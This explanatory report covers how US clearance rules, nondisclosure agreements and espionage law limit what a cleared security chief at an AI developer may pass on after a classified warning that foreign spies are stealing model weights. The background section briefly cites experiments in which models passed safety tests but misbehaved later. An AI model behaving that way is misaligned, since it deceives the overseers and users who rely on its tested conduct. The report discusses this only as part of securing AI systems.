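# Acting on classified intrusion warnings inside AI companies where few staff hold security clearances

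## Background: a warning that most of the company may not hear

A classified intrusion warning is a government notice telling an organisation that someone has probably broken into its computer systems. Only authorised people may learn all or part of its content. Defence contractors, banks and power companies have received government warnings about intruders for years. AI developers hold something that foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal, but few of the people who run their computers have the security clearances that an official must normally check before sharing classified information. Most of the leading developers are American, so mainly American law determines who in the company may be told what.

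### What a state would steal, and why

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research institute's study of how developers could protect weights, points out that training a model costs far more than running it. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four for every three words). A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be inferred from them.

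The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. RAND considers this an advantage for the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice than a small one. It helps mostly against a thief in a hurry. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to leave a network at 100 megabits per second and a little over nine days at a tenth of that speed, and a busy network can easily hide the slower transfer. But slow copying also means that an agency that spots the intruder's access early may be able to warn the company before the copying is finished.

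A state that stole a model would gain more than the money saved on training. Developers add safeguards to their public models and monitor them for misuse, but a stolen copy would escape that monitoring and might lack the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief lacks the reputational, legal and commercial reasons a company has to be careful. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Chinese Communist Party could quickly adapt stolen weights to its own ends. An intruder who can alter files might also tamper with a model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* raises this possibility for systems meant for American infrastructure or defence, citing experiments in which researchers built models that passed safety tests but misbehaved later.

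Unreleased models are especially attractive targets because outsiders have no lawful way to use them. Anyone can question a released model and train a cheaper imitation on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation shows up in the developer's own records of who asked the model what, which probably makes it easier to discuss publicly. It does not work on a model that outsiders cannot query, so a foreign service that wants an unreleased model has to gain access through the company's building, staff or network.

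### How a government can see a theft that the victim cannot

An AI developer's security staff look for intruders by watching the company's own systems for malicious software, logins at odd hours and unusually large data transfers. A competent foreign intelligence service tries to avoid leaving any of these signs by stealing the credentials of a legitimate user or program and then behaving much as that user or program normally does.

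Once the weights have been stolen, the victim has even less evidence to examine. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Banerjee points out that a state could easily give itself away by publishing a stolen model or offering access to it online. The developer could train its models to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, and later try the passphrase on the suspect model. But the developer can't run this test if an intelligence service keeps the copy secret and runs it only on its own machines.

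At least one developer may have missed this. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at an AI laboratory who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the laboratory's work had emerged in China. The story is third-hand, since an insider relayed to Edouard Harris a conversation between the official and an AI worker. It is therefore poor evidence of how common the mistake was, though the mistake is easy to make.

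An intelligence agency may have intercepted the foreign service's messages, broken into a server through which the stolen files pass, or recruited someone in the unit that runs the operation. Any of these could reveal a theft whose traces on the victim's systems look like ordinary work. But a foreign service that learns how it was watched will change its habits, and an exposed informant may be imprisoned or killed. This is why, as CSET notes, some of the intelligence that would help AI companies may be too sensitive to share.

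A state could plausibly be inside a leading AI developer unnoticed. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale devised by RAND. According to Faisal's summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), a developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. In its own risk report of August 2026, however, Anthropic said that defending against state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws was outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no other leading developer could meet that standard either.

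So far there are only proposals for how agencies should pass on what they know. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against hidden tampering, recommends a dedicated centre through which agencies would send developers real-time alerts about operations against the AI sector, along with analysis linking attacks to particular adversaries. The US government's AI Action Plan also calls for an information-sharing centre, but according to the paper, it would serve infrastructure sectors that use AI and leave out the companies that build it.

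### Who may hear a secret

The United States classifies national security information at three levels, based on the harm that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The levels are Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Intelligence from sensitive sources often carries further restrictions, so even most people with a Top Secret clearance are not allowed to see it.

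A personnel clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. An official may show a cleared person a classified document only if that person also has a need-to-know, meaning that he or she requires the information for an authorised task. This rule applies even to a general with a Top Secret clearance.

A facility clearance is a similar finding about a company. Despite the name, it concerns the company itself, including who owns and controls it, rather than a building. The two are separate, so a person can hold a clearance while working for a company that has none.

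A secure room is a space the government has accredited for reading and discussing classified material. For the most sensitive intelligence, it must be a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which is built to resist eavesdropping. Visitors leave their phones outside, and anyone who receives a warning there must leave the document behind and return to work with only what they remember.

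### The running example

In this invented case, an AI developer has trained a model that it has not yet released, and keeps the model's weights on a cluster, a large group of linked computers. About 40 engineers run the cluster. Neither they nor the chief executive hold security clearances. The head of security does, and he is the only person at the company who will ever know all the facts of the case.

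An intelligence agency invites this cleared security chief to a secure room. An officer tells him that a foreign intelligence service probably has access to the cluster, and names one service account that the intruders are using. A service account is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person, and on a cluster such accounts start jobs and move files. The officer then forbids him to tell anyone at the company how the agency knows, which country's service is responsible, or what the account is called.

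The account name is an indicator, a technical trace that defenders can search for, and it is by far the most useful thing he has heard. Without the prohibition, he would follow the usual routine and give the name to two or three engineers, who would pull the account's login records, see which machines it had touched, work out how the intruders got it, and shut them out everywhere at once. Finding and removing an intruder's access and closing the way in is called remediation, and it depends on the people who know the cluster best.

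He cannot type the account name into a request. He cannot ask an engineer to look only at that account, because the request would reveal which account is suspected. Even if he could disable it himself, the engineers whose jobs depended on it would want to know why their work had stopped, and the intruders might notice and wonder why too. He also cannot simply take the problem to the chief executive, who sets the budget and the release date and can overrule him on both, but knows less than he does about the danger. The agency said only "probably", so if the engineers find nothing in the first week, he will have to decide whether they looked in the wrong place or the agency was mistaken, without discussing it with any of them.

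The security chief's background, at least, is realistic. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's global head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of *Financial Times* reporting, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on the company's board. People with such careers will usually have held government clearances, but a past clearance does not by itself entitle anyone to a briefing today.

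The example raises two questions. The first is how the security chief can get engineers to find and close the intrusion when they do not know why he is asking, without breaking the law or exposing the agency's source. The second is whether a warning that one person has heard, and cannot explain, can change how the company protects itself after the immediate scare is over. The answer is unclear, because developers release models quickly and tend to resent whatever slows their researchers down.

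### What the public record contains

There is no known public case of an AI developer acting on a classified warning that someone was stealing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, but a leak is different from a foreign intelligence service breaking into a cluster.

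The closest public lead from 2026 is weak. TokenFeed's *China May Have Read Anthropic's Homework* relays a report by the news site Semafor that the White House restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos model partly because officials feared a group linked to China had already gained access to it. The White House had not confirmed this, and even if the report is right, using a model gives a group much less than holding its weights.

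The lack of publicly known cases proves little about whether agencies have sent such warnings. If an agency had warned a developer and the developer had quietly removed the intruders, both would have had strong reasons to keep it from the public, and the one employee who knew the full story would have been forbidden to tell it. Such cases may have happened, but outsiders can't count them. It would be rash to assume either that warnings work well in secret or that nobody has ever sent one. The evidence therefore has to come from the law on secrets, industries with a longer history of government warnings, and what AI developers have done in related situations.

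One such situation became public in December 2026, when *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal it. The conversations had begun in the summer and stayed secret for months. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, but a day later *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

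So developers will sometimes change course when an intelligence agency privately asks them to, and keep quiet about it. The security chief's position is harder in one respect, because he has to start from a fact that came from outside the company and that his colleagues cannot check. In the encryption case, the companies had brought the problem to the government themselves, so people inside already understood what the request was about.

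According to the same Reuters report, the NSA is also considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, though it was not clear whether the proposal would become a formal rule. If it did, developers would employ more cleared people, but the new clearances would go to cryptography staff, who may not be the engineers who maintain the cluster.

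## What a company needs before it can receive a classified warning

An American agency can share classified information with someone at a company in two ways. The first requires the government to have already approved the whole organisation to receive classified information, which can take more than a year. In the second, the agency uses its own authority to give one named person access, and the employer needs no approval. The security chief in the running example could have received his warning either way. If his company was unapproved, he may be the only cleared person there, whereas an approved company normally has a cleared person at the very top.

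The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020; 32 CFR Part 117) sets the rules for approved companies. It binds every executive agency that releases classified information to industry and every company that receives it.

### How a company obtains a facility clearance

A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a facility clearance; the company cannot apply for itself. They can sponsor it only if it needs access to classified information to bid for or carry out work that meets a legitimate government need. The work can be under a contract, licence, research agreement or grant.

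This is awkward for a developer that only wants to hear warnings, because the rule defines need-to-know as needing the information for a classified contract or programme, and the security chief needs the account name to protect his employer's own product on a commercial cluster. A developer that already works for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies will find a sponsor more easily. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that his company was the first frontier AI developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and people who support a model there may well have to see classified material. But a clearance obtained this way is for that work. An agency that wanted to use it for a warning about the commercial cluster would still have to connect the warning to a classified programme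 or use its power to brief an individual.

Once a company has a sponsor, one of five bodies decides whether it is eligible: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence or the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Defense delegates this decision to its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also acts for many civilian departments. The company must be organised under American law, be in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful dealing, and employ enough cleared people to run its security programme. Officials can still refuse if they judge the risk to national security unacceptable.

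Three jobs must be in the hands of people cleared to the same level as the company:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations. In a small company this is likely to be the chief executive.
- The facility security officer directs the protection of classified information.
- The insider threat official runs a programme to spot employees who might misuse their access.

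One person may hold more than one of these jobs, and a security chief could easily take the last two.

Officials then look at everyone else who can influence the company's management, such as directors, other executives and majority shareholders. They can require these people to obtain clearances or let the company formally exclude them. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution declaring that the director does not need classified information, will not have it and can effectively be kept from it. It must also state that the director's position does not allow him or her to harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

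The government separately reviews a company's foreign interests. The company discloses them on a form, and officials consider who holds its shares, who can appoint its directors, and whether it depends on foreign loans or income. They also consider whether the foreign governments concerned have a record of spying on American targets. Foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify a company, but the required safeguards get stricter as the foreign owner's power grows. For a shareholder too small to put anyone on the board, a board resolution may be enough. If the investor is entitled to a seat but does not control the company, the board needs at least one cleared American outside director. An owner with effective control may have to accept a special security agreement, and the government must then normally make a further finding before the company can see Top Secret information or the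 most sensitive intelligence. Alternatively, the owner can transfer its voting rights to cleared American citizens whom the government has approved.

Foreign investment can complicate a company's access to classified warnings, and AI developers raise very large sums abroad. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic. If such an investor has no right to a board seat, its stake is probably an inconvenience rather than an obstacle, although each new funding round can reopen the question.

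At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has completed the process. DCSA granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This is only one case, and a company with simpler ownership might be cleared faster. But an intruder copying a terabyte at the slow rate described earlier needs only about nine days, so waiting for an attack before starting the process would leave a developer far too little time.

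Officials may grant a company interim eligibility at their discretion while they finish their checks. They may also grant eligibility limited to a single contract, agreement or circumstance. Limited eligibility could suit an intrusion warning, since the agency could confine it to its own information about one incident. But the agency has to show a compelling need and formally accept the risk, and the company must still meet the other conditions, including having cleared managers, which limits the time it saves.

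The cost is harder to estimate. The government pays for the background investigations and does not charge for the clearance. The company pays for the people who run the programme, their training and record-keeping, and any secure space it decides to build. The salaries of a few security officers are unlikely to deter a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

### Cleared, but with nowhere to keep a secret

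A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to keep classified documents. Officials must first decide that it can store them safely, so a company may hold a Top Secret clearance without owning an approved safe. In that case, its cleared employees read classified material at a government office or at another contractor's premises.

This arrangement is sensible for a developer that expects a few warnings a year, because it avoids putting vaults and classified computers in a building full of uncleared researchers, but it is slow. If the agency learns at midnight that the intruders have switched to a different account, it cannot tell the security chief by email or ordinary telephone. He has to travel to a place where he may lawfully see the information.

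Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010, sets the common standard for SCIFs, the rooms reserved for the most sensitive intelligence. An official from the responsible agency reviews the plans, inspects the finished room and accredits it before anyone may use it. The technical standards cover wall strength, soundproofing, locks, alarms, and the ducts and cables through which sound or electronic signals might escape.

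A developer again needs a sponsor to get such a room accredited. Under the industrial security rule, accreditation follows from a contract in which the company has accepted the extra security terms, so a developer cannot build the room on its own initiative and then ask an agency to approve it. A room built for one cleared person would also stand empty most of the year. That person will more likely borrow one at an FBI field office or a defence contractor.

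The ban on phones extends to his laptop and smartwatch, because any of them might record or transmit. Even a medical device with a wireless connection may need approval in advance. The computers inside belong to classified networks and have no link to his company's systems, so he cannot log in to the cluster during the meeting, look up what the account named by the intelligence officer did last night, and ask a better question.

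A cleared employee who has to rely on memory can bring back the name of one service account and perhaps an internet address. He will not remember a list of 50 addresses or the fingerprint of a malicious file, which is 64 characters long in one common format. If he gets one digit of the account name wrong, he may spend a week monitoring a harmless program.

He also cannot write the name down in the car park, because under the rule, restating classified information in a new form produces more classified information. A note on his phone would be a classified document on a device not approved to hold one, even if no one else ever read it. If the information is too long to memorise, he needs the agency to write a version that he may take away.

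### Companies without defence contracts

Power companies and banks also need warnings about foreign hackers, but many have no classified contracts. President Obama's Executive Order 13691 of February 2015 addressed this by making the Department of Homeland Security one of the bodies that can admit companies to the classified system. The Code of Federal Regulations accordingly provides for a classified critical infrastructure protection programme for sharing information about cyber threats. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides which people and organisations may take part, and the department does much of the work that a facility security officer would otherwise do.

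The programme comes much closer to what the security chief needs, because it is meant to help companies defend themselves. But its approval does not count as a facility clearance, other agencies do not have to accept it as one, and it does not entitle a company to store classified material. A developer in the programme might receive a Secret briefing from Homeland Security but still be unable, as a company, to receive a report that the NSA holds at a higher classification.

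Whether an AI developer qualifies is less clear. The rule refers to "critical infrastructure partners" and doesn't list eligible industries. The government has long counted information technology as critical infrastructure, and a developer could argue that it belongs in that sector, especially now that hospitals, banks and public agencies rely on its models. But officials usually think of critical infrastructure as things whose failure would hurt the public. A model keeps working after someone copies its weights, and the harm comes later, from what the thief does with the copy.

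The wording allows Homeland Security to admit AI developers, but whether it does is a policy choice. The separate information-sharing centre planned in the AI Action Plan would leave developers out, which is not an encouraging sign.

The industrial security rule also expressly leaves an agency free to give an individual access to its own classified information under separate executive orders. The person must still meet the agency's conditions for access, but the employer doesn't need a sponsor, a facility security officer or a review of its shareholders. Sometimes the access covers a single briefing.

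A private briefing is the obvious way for an agency to tell one person one fact, and it is probably how a developer with no government work would hear a warning. The drawback is that, after the meeting, such a company has no cleared manager with a duty to act on threat reports, no approved place to keep notes, and possibly no second person the security chief could talk to, even if the agency agreed.

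### Why few employees can be cleared

A developer cannot solve this by obtaining clearances for the 40 engineers who run its cluster. The rule limits a company's requests to the minimum number of employees its classified work requires, and forbids building up a "cache of cleared employees" for later use. An engineer who maintains a commercial cluster has no classified work. He may one day need a secret urgently, but the company has no grounds to request a clearance before then.

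Other employees are ineligible for a clearance because they are not US citizens. Leading AI developers recruit researchers and engineers from all over the world, but the rule requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may involve classified information. The one narrow exception is the limited access authorisation, which officials may grant when a non-citizen has rare skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. A cluster engineer from Canada or India might conceivably meet that test, but the authorisation would not help with an intrusion warning because it does not cover intelligence information or anything Top Secret. These restrictions also apply to permanent residents, however long they have lived in the United States.

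Citizens seeking a clearance face mainly paperwork and delay. An applicant proves citizenship, gives fingerprints and completes a long personal questionnaire, and investigators then check the answers. If the decision is favourable, the applicant signs a non-disclosure agreement. The company can start the process before a recruit's first day, but only after the recruit has accepted a written offer, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance being granted. If nothing adverse has turned up, officials may grant temporary eligibility while the investigation continues, normally for a year at most. The authority responsible for the most sensitive intelligence decides separately whether someone with temporary eligibility can have access to it.

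If someone who recently left government has a finding of eligibility still in force, and the investigation behind it is recent enough, a cleared company can rely on that finding without starting again. Once eligibility has lapsed, the government has to make a new decision. Developers therefore have a practical reason to hire former FBI and NSA staff, apart from what those people know about spies. Earlier eligibility rarely helps with engineers, who have mostly spent their careers at technology companies and universities.

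Outsiders know little about how many AI employees hold clearances, partly because companies may not legally use their facility clearances for advertising or promotion. They may, however, advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Anthropic's clearance appears in a public court order because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the administration declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued. The government argued, among other things, that the company was a security risk because it employed foreign nationals.

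AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals* describes a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He said that Anthropic personnel undergo the government vetting required for access to classified information and that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared personnel in the same way for development work.

Both sides may have been right, because they were talking about different people. Ramasamy's statement can hardly mean that every Anthropic employee holds a clearance, because under the rule a company may not request clearances for staff who do not need them, and nearly all foreign nationals are ineligible. The Pentagon was worried about the foreign employees, and vetting the Americans who work on government models does not address that concern. But employing foreigners is not evidence that any of them is a spy, and DCSA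 was free to consider Anthropic's workforce during 18 months of vetting.

In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case on other grounds, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge found that by then the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust". She noted that the Pentagon had granted the Top Secret clearance when the disputed restrictions on Claude were already in place.

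A parallel case under a different procurement law had the opposite outcome. According to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington held on 25 September, with one judge dissenting, that the Secretary had acted reasonably in treating Claude as a supply chain risk. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

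A company's clearance depends on its commercial relationship with the government. Officials may end its eligibility when it no longer needs classified information for government work. A developer that lost its contracts in a dispute over terms of use could lose its clearance too, even though foreign intelligence services would be just as interested in its weights. An agency could still brief an individual, but it would be dealing with a company that another part of the government had called untrustworthy.

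OpenAI's position is less well documented. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to a press account quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported that the agreement lets the military run OpenAI's models on its classified network. OpenAI said that cleared engineers would help with the deployment and that cleared safety researchers would be involved. It did not say how many, or whether any of them also look after the systems on which it trains and stores unreleased models. A security chief would most want the staff who look after those systems to be cleared, but serving government customers gives a company little reason to choose them for clearance.

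### Google DeepMind and British clearances

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a company organised under British law cannot hold an American facility clearance, although its American parent can. Britain has a comparable system. Regular access to Secret material usually requires Security Check clearance, and regular access to Top Secret material requires Developed Vetting. A government body, United Kingdom Security Vetting, carries out the checks. Individuals need a sponsor there too, and a company that keeps Secret material on its premises needs a facility security clearance, formerly called List X. Britain is somewhat more flexible about nationality. A foreigner who has lived in the country long enough for meaningful checks can often obtain Security Check clearance, though some posts are open only to British nationals. A French engineer in London might therefore be allowed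 to hear a warning based on British intelligence. If the same warning came from the NSA through its British counterpart, GCHQ, the Americans would normally control who could see it, and he would probably not be told.

### When the chief executive and the board are not cleared

In the running example, the security chief holds a clearance and the chief executive does not. An ordinary cleared contractor could not stay in that position for long if its chief executive was also its senior management official, because that official must be cleared, stay fully informed about the company's classified operations, and make decisions in light of classified threat reports. The official cannot delegate this responsibility to a subordinate. The rule is evidently meant to ensure that someone with real power over the company can hear about a threat.

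A company's chief executive may still be uncleared for several reasons, such as being new to the job. While officials investigate him, the board can temporarily exclude him if an employee with the right clearance can carry out his duties under the rule. The security chief might be that substitute, as long as he can do both jobs. He would then be responsible for the company's classified affairs in the chief executive's place, without gaining any say over its budget or release dates.

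The company may also have put its government work into a subsidiary with its own cleared manager. The government assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately, and can decide that the parent does not need a clearance. This protects the government's secrets by keeping the parent's foreign shareholders and uncleared executives away from classified contracts. It is much less useful against the intrusion in the example, because the security chief would be cleared through the subsidiary, while the cluster, the unreleased model and the 40 engineers all belong to the parent.

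Or the company may have no clearance, and the agency may have briefed its head of security as an individual. This fits the example best, since nobody else there is cleared.

Formally excluding directors leaves a similar gap. The resolution certifies that an excluded director cannot harm the performance of classified contracts, which may be true. But that director can still vote against the money for replacing every login on the commercial cluster, because the cluster is not part of a classified contract. A facility security officer's authority is limited in the same way. The rule covers the protection of classified information, and the weights of a commercial model are not classified, so the officer has only as much authority over the cluster as the company chooses to give.

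Clearing the chief executive in advance, if he is an American citizen and willing to go through the process, would let the agency brief him within a day or so if it later decided that he needed to know. Without a clearance, he would have to wait for an investigation or for the agency to make an exception. A clearance alone would not entitle him to hear this warning, and the officer in the example has forbidden the security chief to tell anyone at the company the account's name.

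A director with a security clearance could also help. OpenAI's board includes a former head of the NSA, although it is not public whether he currently has access to classified information. With the agency's permission, the security chief could explain the danger to such a director, who could then press the chief executive to provide money or delay the release. But the director could not give the reason, and could be outvoted by the rest of the board.

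## What the cleared person may not say, and to whom

Even if one of the developer's directors holds a current Top Secret clearance, the security chief may not tell her which account the intruders are using. A clearance meets only one of the three legal conditions for hearing a secret, which the Obama administration set in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Congress has legislated on nuclear weapons secrets but has left most other classification rules to presidents, as Lauren Harper complained in September 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

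### Three conditions for hearing a secret

Under section 4.1 of the order, a person may have access to classified information if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed an approved non-disclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. The director meets the first condition and presumably the second. She meets the third only if the agency decides that she needs this particular fact.

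The 40 engineers fail at an earlier step, and the chief cannot fix this by having them sign the government's nondisclosure agreement. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the body at the National Archives that supervises the classification system, addressed this idea in the 1990s. Its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* says uncleared people should not sign, even if they may need a clearance soon. The company's own confidentiality agreements don't count either, because the government has not approved them for this purpose.

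The order defines need-to-know as an executive-branch finding that someone requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful governmental function. This definition fits the chief better than the one in the industrial security rule, which is tied to classified contracts. He is helping the government frustrate a foreign intelligence operation, even if his employer mainly wants to save its model. By the same reasoning, the engineer who would search the account's login records needs the name more than the chief does.

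Inside a company, the person who holds the information usually applies the test. ISOO tells each holder to confirm a colleague's identity, clearance and need-to-know before sharing anything. On an ordinary defence contract, a cleared manager makes this judgment many times a week about people working on the same project. But he makes it on the government's behalf, and the government can take the decision away. The officer in the example did so by forbidding the chief to share three of the facts with anyone at the company, even a cleared colleague who might badly need them.

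Even members of Congress, who do not ordinarily go through clearance investigations, must have a need-to-know.

### What the security chief has signed

The standard agreement is the U.S. Government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, usually called the SF-312. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard Forms* requires a person to sign it before the government grants access, except in certain emergencies.

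The signer promises never to divulge classified information unless he has officially verified that the recipient is authorised to receive it, or the responsible agency has given him written permission in advance. If he is unsure whether something is classified, he must check with an authorised official before telling anyone. The promise covers classified information even if it is unmarked or spoken. It lasts for life unless the government releases him in writing, so resigning would not free him to explain his actions to his former colleagues.

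A cleared person who breaches his nondisclosure agreement can lose his clearance, and the government can also ask a court to stop him from talking. According to ISOO, he is liable only if he knows, or reasonably should know, both that the information is classified and that his action will or "reasonably could" result in its unauthorised disclosure. The form once expressly prohibited "indirect" disclosure. ISOO dropped that word to avoid confusion, but someone who deliberately points a colleague towards a secret can still meet the threshold without stating it.

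### The criminal law

Breaking the agreement is not automatically a crime. No single American statute punishes every unauthorised disclosure, according to *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023). Two provisions of the Espionage Act matter most to the security chief, and each carries up to ten years in prison.

Section 793 of the U.S. Code's Title 18, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, covers information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is marked classified. A person who lawfully has such information commits a crime by willfully passing it to someone not entitled to it, if he has reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. An engineer's loyalty is not a defence, because the test concerns how the information could be used. Intruders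 could certainly use the knowledge that an American agency had spotted their account.

Section 793 also punishes gross negligence, such as letting a document leave its proper place of custody. Mulligan and Elsea found only one civilian charge under that part since 2000, against an FBI agent who pleaded guilty to making false statements instead.

Section 798 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code is narrower but leaves less room for argument. It covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, including anything obtained by intercepting a foreign government's communications. If the agency read the account name in an intercepted message, and the chief knows this, section 798 covers the name itself, even if he discloses it without mentioning the interception.

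The same section also forbids using such information in a way prejudicial to the safety or interest of the United States. So the chief might, in theory, commit an offence without speaking to anyone, for instance by disabling the account himself against the agency's instructions and so alerting the intruders. He should ask the officer what he may do as well as what he may say.

A security officer who said slightly too much to an engineer while trying to stop a theft would be an unusual defendant. The cases that Mulligan and Elsea survey mostly involve people who gave secrets to journalists, lobbyists, websites or, in one instance, a biographer. Prosecutors would have to prove that the officer acted willfully, which in some contexts means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. They would also have to prove that the information was closely held and potentially damaging. Courts treat classification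 as strong but not conclusive evidence of both. However, nobody has won an acquittal by arguing that the public interest justified a disclosure, and the officer could not count on good intentions to protect him.

The cleared person is much more likely to lose his clearance. The order allows officials to withdraw access even for a negligent disclosure, and the company would then have nobody to receive the next warning.

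British law is stricter in some respects. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers more kinds of government information, and a minister can formally notify a person outside the intelligence services that its toughest section applies to them. Prosecutors then do not have to prove that the person's disclosure about intelligence did any damage.

### Four facts in one warning

A warning is seldom secret in every part. The order requires the agency that writes a classified document to indicate which portions are classified, and at what level. In practice, officials put a short mark before each paragraph. The written version of the warning in the running example might carry these invented markings:

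| Part of the warning | Possible marking | What its disclosure might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder probably has access to the cluster | Unclassified or Secret | That someone outside the company can see the intrusion |
| A particular country's service is responsible | Secret | That the agency can recognise this service's work |
| The agency learned this in a particular way | Top Secret, with further restrictions | The intercepted channel or the informant |
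| The intruders are using a named service account | Secret or Top Secret | Which of the intruders' messages or files the agency has seen |

Warnings are also classified for different reasons. The order permits classification only for listed subjects, including intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and weaknesses in systems that bear on national security. If an ally supplied the information in confidence, the order presumes that disclosing it would cause damage. A warning that originated with Britain's GCHQ might therefore carry tighter restrictions than a similar one from an American source.

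The company created the account name, and its engineers see it on their screens every day. The name in the company's own records is not classified, because information can be classified only if it belongs to the government, is produced for it, or is under its control. The secret is the connection between the name and the intruders. Under the order's rule on compilations, which addresses this kind of problem, officials can classify a combination of harmless facts if together they reveal a sensitive relationship.

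An engineer who discovers the intruders on his own, from the company's logs, has therefore not learned a government secret and may discuss what he found. But the chief may not confirm that these are the intruders in the government's warning. Under the order, information stays classified even if the same facts have come out elsewhere without permission, and his confirmation would tell the engineer that the government agrees with him.

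In a spoken briefing, the chief might never see these markings. The officer in the example expressly restricted the source, the country and the account name, but did not say whether the intrusion itself was restricted. Under his agreement, the chief must resolve that doubt before he tells anyone about the intrusion.

### Why changing the words does not help

He cannot get round the restrictions with careful phrasing, for the same reason he could not write the account name down in the car park. Under the order, restating a secret in a new form is derivative classification, and whoever does it must mark the result to match the source and respect the original decision, even if he disagrees with it. Almost all classification is derivative. In 2017, the last year for which ISOO published totals, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight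 First Amendment Institute.

The restriction applies to the warning's meaning, so a sentence can disclose its contents without repeating any of its words. An engineer who mentions an account in a routine maintenance request discloses nothing, even if the warning also names that account.

An order such as "change that password" is harder to judge because it doesn't assert anything. But the Obama administration defined access as the "ability or opportunity" to gain knowledge of classified information, and an order can provide that opportunity if the listener can work out the secret from it. The chief therefore has to consider not only what his words mean but also what a clever engineer who knows him and the cluster would conclude from them.

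### Four sentences to an engineer

Programs on the cluster prove their identity with keys, which are secret strings of characters that work much like passwords. Rotating a key means issuing a new one and canceling the old one. After his briefing, the chief considers four things he could say to the engineer in charge.

The instruction "Rotate every key tonight" probably discloses nothing classified, because it doesn't single out an account or hint at a country or source. The engineer will suspect that something has happened, but he can't tell whether a foreign service has broken in, a colleague has accidentally published a password, or a supplier has reported a flaw. However, if he knows that the chief spent the morning at an FBI office, the word "tonight" may lead him to guess that there was an intrusion. If the existence of the intrusion is itself classified, the chief has given him good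 grounds for that guess. Saying "this week" would reveal less but give the intruders more time.

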